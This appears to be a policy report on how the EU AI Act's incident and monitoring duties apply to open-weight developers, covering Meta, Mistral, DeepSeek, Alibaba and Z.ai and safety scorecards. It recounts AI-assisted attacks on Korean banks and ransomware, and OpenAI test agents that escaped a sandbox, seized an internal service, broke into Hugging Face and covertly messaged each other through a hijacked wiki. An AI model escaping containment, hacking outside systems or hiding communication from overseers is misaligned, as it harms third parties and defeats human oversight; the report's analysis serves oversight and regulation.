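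DeepSeek publishes weights, but the attacker may not have used a downloaded copy. CrowdStrike believed that the attacker had probably reached the model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). DeepSeek would have the attacker's prompts, mixed in with those of the reseller's other customers, only if the reseller forwarded requests to DeepSeek's own service instead of running the model itself. It is not publicly known which the reseller did, or whether DeepSeek noticed anything before CrowdStrike's report.

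Even the attacker's own files did not fully show which models were involved. Coker writes that the attacker asked Claude for help finding groups that trade in stolen Korean data. But Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny points out that at least some of the sessions used them. Anthropic would have had to check its own logs to find out whether a Claude model had answered.

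The attacker's tool was also freely available to download. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported that by 9 October its developer had ended public releases and its page had disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. Later that month, CrowdStrike, which had also found the first campaign, described a separate one in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). That campaign combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Its attacks may have started before the developer withdrew the tool, so they do not show that the withdrawal failed.

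### Misuse that only the developer could have found

Developers that host their own models can find misuse even when the finished product shows no sign that a model was used. Infosecurity Magazine describes a case, from an Anthropic report, in which a criminal used Claude to develop, refine and distribute several versions of ransomware. Someone who had only the ransomware could hardly have known that Claude had helped write it. Anthropic could describe how the criminal had improved it, presumably because the conversations had taken place on its own service.

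If the criminal had done the same work with a downloaded model, investigators would probably have treated the result as ordinary ransomware. This is the clearest advantage of hosting in any of these cases. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases it missed.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

A developer that has records may still be slow to recognise an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. One was a research model it did not intend to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. The models were working as agents, which can take actions on a computer by themselves. They got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them solve the test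 tasks.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that its own monitoring had flagged the activity earlier that week. The company recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, reconstructed what had happened and told the police. It still could not identify the model behind the attack, or tell whether it was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. After OpenAI came forward, DW quoted Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue as saying that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

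OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence of events on its side:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but decided that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, and testing resumed two days later.
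- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **17 July:** OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate activity that it did not yet connect with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence of the connection and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

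OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The entry for 17 July is the most relevant to the Code's duty to search outside sources. OpenAI learned of the incident within a day of its disclosure but saw itself as a possible victim.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the attack by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If a stranger had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, no developer would have had the evidence that OpenAI contributed.

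This was a failure to supervise an internal test, so it is only indirect evidence of how well developers of hosted models monitor their customers. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But misuse by customers may be harder to notice in some ways, because a company knows what its own tests are supposed to do.

The table compares how much of a serious-incident report each developer could have completed once the case was public, whether or not the law required a report. It leaves out PromptLock, which harmed nobody.

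| Information | Alibaba, on LAMEHUG | DeepSeek, on the Korean banks | OpenAI, on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | The day CERT-UA received the reports | Late September to early October | Exact dates |
| Harm and victims | The intended victims, but not necessarily what they lost | At least 68,000 people, with the full extent unconfirmed | Most of the harm, with Hugging Face's help |
| Chain of events | Most of it, from the emails and malware | The broad outline and two of the systems attacked | A detailed account |
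| Model and evidence | The model named by the malware | The model named in the attacker's settings | Both models, from internal records |
| Inputs and outputs | Probably the inputs | Only what CrowdStrike agreed to share | Both |
| Near misses | None from other people's copies | None from other people's copies | The warning signs from May to early July |

Alibaba and DeepSeek could have filed a reasonable initial report, but they would have needed help to produce a full root-cause analysis. OpenAI could have provided nearly everything, but only after it realised that the incident involved its own model.

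### The EU's complaint and the Commission's questions

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September, Euronews (2026) quoted him urging the Office to get access to models and run its own evaluations "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting".

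The complaint does not by itself show that OpenAI missed a deadline. According to OpenAI's timeline, it became aware on 20 July that its models were involved. Under the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a report would have been due by 25 July, four days after the public announcement.

Commentators also disagree about whether the Act required a report. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe and that its provider therefore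 had reporting duties.

The Alliance's argument is strong for GPT-5.6 Sol, since a developer's duties should still apply when it tests a released model with fewer safeguards. The argument is weaker for the research model, which caused most of the damage. But a report on GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly have explained the incident without mentioning the research model.

A second OpenAI case came to light in September. Outside researchers had found that OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. Nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear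 whether any of the Code's deadlines applied.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders that month, which argued that the EU should build its own capacity to check what providers tell it.

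OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records to answer the question about numbers. The Commission would have to interpret the answer differently if it came from a developer whose models run mostly on other people's machines.

### How hard it is to track ordinary use

Ordinary business use of open-weight models is also difficult to trace. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models in the United States. Its first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but "much of that use is hard to track". The committees say a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Those products are much harder to find than telecoms equipment.

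The report has an openly political purpose. In it, the committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, accuse Chinese developers of copying American models, and recommend building an American alternative. This gives them a reason to emphasise how far the models have spread and how little anyone knows about them. They name three companies as sources of documents and briefings: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a programming tool. They also consulted government agencies, researchers and security executives, and received classified briefings that outsiders cannot check.

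The finding about tracking is still credible, because the same difficulty would arise with an American or European open-weight model. The committees could request documents from companies, which a model's developer generally cannot do. They also looked mainly at lawful use by businesses with no strong reason to hide it. Attackers have a reason to hide what they do, so misuse should be harder to track.

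After the July intrusion, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials private. Z.ai, the model's developer, could not observe this work. A rule that forced local copies to report back would have removed that privacy, which was part of what made the model useful.

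### What others can see

Different companies can observe different parts of an attack that uses an open-weight model.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| A company that hosts the model | Its customers' accounts, prompts and answers | What customers do with the answers elsewhere |
| A reseller | Its customers and the requests it passes on | Requests made through other services |
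| A cloud company that rents out processors | Who pays, how much computing they use and where their machines connect | The prompts, if the customer runs the model privately |
| A site that distributes weights | Downloads and modified versions that people publish there | How people use their copies |
| A security company | Malware, infected computers and servers that attackers leave exposed | Attacks that leave none of these |
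| A victim | The attacker's actions on its own network | Which model the attacker used |

The victim can sometimes see more. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, guidance for detecting LAMEHUG, notes that traffic to Hugging Face's model service is abnormal on most company networks. A security team could therefore have noticed an infected computer contacting the service before knowing anything about the malware. This would not work if the attacker ran the model on a separate machine and used it only to prepare the attack.

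Agreements to share such information with the developer would have been most useful in the LAMEHUG case, where a single host was well placed to see the traffic. They would have helped less in the Korean case unless the reseller had cooperated, and they would not help at all when a model runs entirely on an attacker's own hardware.

Hosts also have to recognise an attack before they can report it. A request for a command that lists a computer's files looks much the same whether it comes from malware or a system administrator. CERT-UA knew that LAMEHUG was malicious because it had the emails and the program. A host with only the prompts might have had little reason to investigate.

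### The cases nobody found

Investigators found these cases partly through traces that a more careful attacker could have avoided. The attacker who targeted the Korean banks left folders open to the public. LAMEHUG contacted a named model through a well-known service, and the university researchers uploaded PromptLock themselves. Databases may be missing any number of cases that left no such traces.

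Investigators detect an unknown share of the misuse of both open-weight and hosted models, and that share almost certainly differs between the two. Three known cases would mean six real ones if investigators found half of them, but 300 if they found one in a hundred. Known cases therefore cannot show which kind of model attackers misuse more often.

Publicity also distorts the counts. Security companies gain attention by announcing a new kind of AI attack, so they may look harder for malware that calls a model than for malware that a model only helped to write. Developers that host their models decide which cases of the misuse they find to publish.

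## What Meta, Mistral and other weight-publishing developers have disclosed

Meta has published a detailed Framework but refused to sign the Code. Mistral signed it, so the AI Office may see much more of its safety work than the public does. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not among the original Signatories. Meta's documents give the fullest account among these companies of how a large developer decides whether to publish weights. They contain far more about testing before release than about monitoring afterwards.

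### What a company's documents can prove

A Framework describes what a company intends to do. Outsiders can hold the company to it, but it does not prove that staff ran the promised tests or acted on the results. Published test results are better evidence, provided they describe the version people use. Meta admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, while the released version scored lower (Fortune, 2026). Those benchmarks measured performance rather than safety, but the results in a safety report could also come from an unreleased version. Open weights help outsiders check, because anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests on the published version.

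A company that has published nothing may still have sent extensive documentation to the AI Office. The European Commission says the Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Under the Code, Signatories give the Office their Frameworks and Model Reports, but they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

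It may also have sent very little. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the training data summary the Act requires. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

### Which published models are large enough to be in the class

The duties in Article 55 cover only models with systemic risk, and many well-known open-weight models probably fall below the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. Most of these models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. Their training compute can therefore be estimated with the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. The table uses figures that the developers published for their main training runs.

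| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, 2025) | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, 2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |

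Only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the training computation threshold. Meta released it before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to make it comply. The other four models would have needed at least twice as much computation to exceed the threshold. Later training also counts, but it would have had to use more computation than the main training run to make up the difference.

It is harder to tell whether the newest models cross the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It would cross the threshold if Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens, as it did Llama 4 Scout a year and a half earlier. It could easily have done so, especially as developers now use much more computation in the later stages of training.

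A model below the threshold can still qualify through its capabilities, and this becomes more likely as open-weight models catch up with the best hosted ones. The European Commission describes the threshold as under review, so it may change.

### Meta's return to open weights

Meta was for years the best-known Western publisher of large open-weight models, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a hosted model for its own app and website. In August, however, it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a permissive licence (Chan, 2026). In an essay published the same day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that a few companies or governments should not control advanced AI. Meta also said it would publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026).

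Meta did so on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. By then it had launched a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would publish that version's weights.

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Public |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Not public |
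| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Not public |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Not public at launch |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | October 2026 | Public |

Meta is therefore again a good test of whether an open-weight developer can meet the duties, though its newest model is not. Llama 4 was a poor test because it was below the threshold and its terms withheld the licence from people and companies based in the EU, though people there could still use products built on it.

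### How Meta decides whether to release a model

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55, so its Framework is the natural place to look for its alternative to the Code.

Meta wrote the first version of its framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), to fulfil a promise that it and other companies had made in May 2024 in connection with an international AI summit in Seoul. The framework divided models into three levels of risk. Meta revised these levels in April 2026 in a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

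| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | Release | Deploy |
| High risk | Do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical risk | Stop development while looking for safeguards | Continue only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
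| Attackers who fine-tune the model | Not mentioned explicitly | Considered before any release of weights |
| Monitoring of open-weight models | A subject for future research | No specific method |
| Incidents | No specific provision | A response programme |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version significantly more rigorous. The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" loosens the policy less than the wording suggests, because in 2025 Meta already intended to bring high-risk models down to moderate and allowed the release of moderate ones. The new version can also place more models at the critical level. Meta used to reserve that level for a model without which a particular attack could not happen. Now a model can reach it if its further development could "substantially contribute" to an attack.

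Meta's most important improvement for open weights is in testing. In 2025 it promised only to account for the tools that attackers might add to a model. It now says that, before publishing weights, it will consider attackers who continue the model's training, and will itself train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, and the approach fits the Code's rules on testing.

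Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard is much less demanding. A model above moderate risk would have to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions on a biology test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers used typical attacks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them if the method of release increases the risk.

Meta doesn't specify whether the typical attacks include fine-tuning, though its broader commitment to consider attackers who retrain the model supports including it. If they do, a high-risk open-weight model would have almost no chance of passing, because fine-tuning can reduce refusals to nearly zero, and Meta would have to keep the model on its own servers. If the attacks are only prompts, the figures would show very little about the safety of published weights.

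In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally treats it as high-risk and runs more realistic tests. Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model completed an attack on a simulated company network in at least one of ten attempts without setting off any alarms. Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated attack once in ten attempts, but that simulation did not penalise alarms, so the result would not by itself meet Meta's criterion.

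The Framework may also miss some models that the Act covers. It applies to what Meta calls "Frontier AI", which has a computation threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be in the EU's top class but would come under the Framework only if Meta expected it to have advanced capabilities in one of the risk areas. Meta could easily close this gap, since the Framework allows for other thresholds as standards develop.

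By October 2026 Meta was citing a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so some of these provisions may have changed.

### Monitoring and incidents at Meta

In 2025 Meta listed "more advanced methods for performing post-release monitoring of open source AI models" as future research. In the April 2026 version, Meta kept almost the same sentence but removed the words "open source". Meta also promised there to monitor its products for malicious cyber activity and for breaches of its safeguards, and to keep checking that the safeguards work after deployment.

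These promises cover Meta's app, its website and its paid service for developers. They would satisfy a good part of Measure 3.5 for traffic on Meta's own servers, but the Framework does not describe how Meta would learn about the use of downloaded copies. Meta could still be doing this, for instance by having staff read security reports and look for dangerous modified versions on Hugging Face, but a regulator who had only the Framework would have no reason to assume so.

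Meta says that its incident response programme includes "identifying incidents from both internal and external sources, and reporting critical incidents as appropriate". The search of external sources matches Measure 9.1 and is the part that matters most for open weights. The promise to report is much looser than the Code's, because Meta gives no deadlines and does not say who would receive the reports or what makes an incident critical. It does promise to update its public safety report promptly if a model is involved in a major incident.

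Meta may already have had reason to use this programme. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had been involved in recent high-profile hacking incidents.

Meta also says it may re-evaluate existing models when it revises the Framework. It does not explain what it would do if re-evaluation showed that a model whose weights it had already published was high-risk. In that case, the Code would require a Signatory to consider withdrawing the model.

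### The release of Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open was the first large model that Meta published after revising its Framework. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model met the company's release thresholds. Meta also gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and reported "strong safeguards" in the risk categories it measured.

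Deliberate fine-tuning would probably remove the effects of extra refusal training. The safety case for Muse Spark Open is therefore much stronger if Meta found the model's risk moderate with no safeguards in place than if the rating depended on the model's refusals.

On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced that its software supported both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model. Honest users want these tools because adapting a model is one of the main reasons to download one. But the tools also make it easier for an attacker to fine-tune the model, which Meta, in its Framework, tells its testers to anticipate.

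Meta published detailed results in a model card on release day, but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". Under the April Framework, moving a model from closed to open release is a reason to update its safety report promptly, and new reports should appear "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". A short delay may not break that promise, but it means outsiders could download the weights before they could read Meta's full case for publishing them.

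Meta announced its safety report on the original Muse Spark the day it launched the model. The report covers the evidence behind the launch decision, how Meta made that decision and how it protects the weights. A second report covers Muse Spark 1.1 in much the same way. Meta was therefore slower to publish a full report for Muse Spark Open, the only large Muse model it could not withdraw after release. If Muse Spark Open counts as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act, Meta may have given the AI Office more information than it published.

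Meta named seven companies that hosted the model at launch, which could in principle share information about abuse. But users can also run the model without a hosting company. Meta advertised that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights would take up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so users have to compress them to roughly half that size or less.

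### Mistral's signature and what it covers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the French company Mistral signed the Code. Mistral's main open-weight releases include Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It has kept the weights of some other models private, such as Mistral Medium 3 in 2025.

Whether the safety duties apply depends on the model. Mistral Large 2 uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, so it would have crossed the training-compute threshold with about 13.6 trillion tokens of training data, and the count Osborne cited put it above the threshold. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, more than five times as many, but uses only 41 billion for each token, so it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. The newer and more capable model could therefore have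 taken less computation to train than the older one.

Whether Mistral Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk depends on the same figures and on how its capabilities compare with those of the leading models. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. If Large 3 or Large 4 is in this class, it was released too late to qualify for the extended compliance deadline of August 2027.

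For any model in the class, Mistral has accepted every commitment described earlier, including post-market monitoring and the incident deadlines. It must also finish its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If none of its models is in the class, the Safety and Security chapter currently requires nothing of it. The signature is therefore good evidence of which rules Mistral has agreed to follow, but not of how it tests its models or how many incidents it has found.

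Mistral's terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, prohibit customers from using its products to create malware, exploit vulnerabilities or get around safety filters. In 2025, Mistral's privacy policy allowed it to keep prompts and answers from its paid developer interface for 30 days to look for abuse, unless the customer had arranged for no data to be kept. Mistral can therefore detect at least some breaches on its own servers.

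Mistral's position on downloads is much weaker because it published Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use the model for. Someone who writes malware with a downloaded copy therefore breaks no term of the licence, and Mistral has no breach of use restrictions to look for.

Many customers choose Mistral because it cannot see how they use its models. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reports that the company promotes Large 4 for coding and cyber defence, and stresses that organisations can run it on their own computers. A bank that wants to keep its security weaknesses private has good reason to avoid a hosted model. Mistral could ask such customers to report incidents as part of a support contract, which would give it some information without access to their prompts. This requirement would not cover people who download the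 model without a contract.

Attackers can also use the skills that make a model useful for cyber defence, so a developer that advertises those skills would struggle to argue that its model poses no cyber risk worth testing.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

None of these three Chinese companies was on the Commission's first list of Signatories in August 2025. The Act still applies to the models they offer for download in the EU, and a company with a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative there.

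This gives the Commission a contact, but enforcing a decision against a company with little business in Europe may still be difficult. The maximum fine would be large for Alibaba because of its very large turnover. For a smaller company, losing access to European customers and hosting companies might be a bigger threat than the fine.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper about its R1 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could draw dangerous content from the model and that further fine-tuning could weaken its built-in protections. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that a separate risk-control system raised it to a higher level. DeepSeek can run that system on its own service, but people who download the weights get only the lower level of protection unless they add a system of their own.

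In 2025, Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The Code encourages developers to offer tools like these to people who run their models.

In May 2024, Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) signed an agreement to each publish a document on how they manage severe risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign it, but both joined a separate set of Chinese safety commitments later that year.

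These disclosures mostly concern safeguards. DeepSeek's is the most useful for judging open-weight release because it separates the safety of the model from that of the hosted service. But a general safety rating does not show whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable once anyone can alter it, which the Code requires developers to determine. The companies may have addressed this in confidential documents, particularly if they have notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

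### The AI Office's first requests for information

According to Mätzler, whose company represents AI developers in the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers with systemic-risk models additional questions on Article 55. He concludes that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are in the systemic-risk class, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

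In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the safety questions covered:

- how developers protect their models from theft;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

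For a developer that publishes weights, the question about monitoring is probably the hardest to answer and the one about theft the easiest.

The number of companies that received the safety questions is unclear. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. Euractiv links that number to the copyright questions and says the Commission asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety, so the safety group is probably smaller. According to Borak, the recipients as a whole were in the United States, Europe and Asia. They could include Chinese developers, but the Commission did not name the recipients.

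Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none replied immediately. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already worked closely with some of them. A company that received no request might therefore have cooperated early, or the Commission might have considered its models less important.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers publicly known to have received safety questions from the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office wrote to them about the summer's hacking incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. OpenAI publishes some weights, including gpt-oss, but these questions concerned agents it had run itself. It is not publicly known whether Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai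 received a request.

A request is a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. The answers will probably remain confidential, but the Office has other sources of information. Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A company that notices a failed safeguard in its downloaded copy can now tell the Office directly, even if the original developer cannot see the problem.

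## How scorecards grade developers that publish weights

Four published scorecards cover companies that release model weights, but none uses the Code as its grading criteria. Two grade companies' written policies. A third grades what companies have published about their own conduct, and the fourth, the broadest, also uses test results, news reports and lawsuits. Meta appears in all four, ranking fourth of 12 companies, fourth of nine, joint fifth of 16 and last of six.

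### Where the criteria come from

The criteria used by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, resemble the Code fairly closely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, adapted them from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and updated the study in March 2026. The 65 weighted criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. To score well, a company's Framework must set out how much risk it will accept, which measurements would show that a model has become too dangerous, and which safeguards must then be in place. The Code requires much of this too. But Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria only as similar to some of the Code's provisions, and leave a proper comparison to future work.

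The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers much more in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The Index has 37 indicators in six domains. Some overlap with the Code, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and the reporting of serious incidents. Others have no counterpart there, such as military use and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The institute shows its reviewers relevant passages from the Code and from American state laws, but only as background, and encourages them to use their own judgment. In the domain on safety frameworks, it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the two gradings are not fully independent on that subject.

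A third set of criteria comes from eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, information sharing, weight security and watermarks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 indicators. The commitments are older than the Code and much vaguer.

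The earliest grading dates from 2023. On 27 October, shortly before an international summit on AI safety, the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers of the most advanced models. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the recommendations.

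| Grading | Companies | Evidence | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | Frameworks only | 0% to 100% for each criterion, in seven steps |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | A letter grade for each domain |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | The companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024 | 0 or 1 for each indicator |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | 6 | Safety policies written for the British government | 0, 1 or 2 for each practice |

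### Documents and conduct

SaferAI grades only documents. A company gets a higher mark for "we will" than for "we may consider", and no mark for a safeguard that it uses but leaves out of its Framework. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this method can underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate one that breaks its promises. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its Framework to share test results. SaferAI also helped one of the companies it graded, G42, which came third, to write its Framework.

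The 2023 review also graded policies. Fifteen people with backgrounds in AI safety, regulation and forecasting took part, and at least two of them scored or checked each item. They gave two points if a policy met the recommended practice, one if it "maybe" did and none if it did not.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure what companies had done, but accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. A zero means that they found insufficient evidence, so the company may still have acted. This distinction matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep the details private.

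The Index is the only one of the four that includes direct measurements of how models behave. Its reviewers saw results from several public safety benchmarks, which varied widely among companies that publish their best models. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts that a model should refuse, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 0.94, the highest of the eight models with results. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.78, about the same as Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 0.40. Meta's Muse Spark had no result. These benchmarks don't test how a model behaves after someone has fine-tuned it.

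Reviewers also considered reported incidents, lawsuits and the treatment of whistleblowers. For the rest of the evidence, they relied largely on company documents and a survey, which Meta and Z.ai answered but Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

### The scores

In SaferAI's grading, total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company with the best mark given on each criterion would have scored 51%. Meta scored 21% overall, with 23% for risk identification (the median was 16%), 27% for risk analysis (17%), 20% for risk treatment (21%) and 15% for risk governance (20%). It received the highest mark of any company, 41%, for describing how a model could lead to a catastrophe, because its Framework set out specific scenarios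 for each outcome it wanted to prevent.

Stelling and colleagues graded the 2025 version of Meta's Framework, not the April 2026 revision. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Index.

Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no score because none of them had published a Framework. The Index's reviewers count a missing framework against a company. They gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-.

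The Index has seven reviewers, though not all of them grade every domain. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get a total. Scores range from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic had the highest total, 2.66, a C+.

| Domain | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
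|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Total** | **1.32** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **0.33** |

Of these five companies, only Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral were publishing the weights of their best models when the institute collected its evidence. Alibaba released the weights of other models but kept those of its best model private. Meta scored 1.32 during the months when its best model was available only as a hosted service. xAI, which hosted its best model, also failed, with a score of 0.65.

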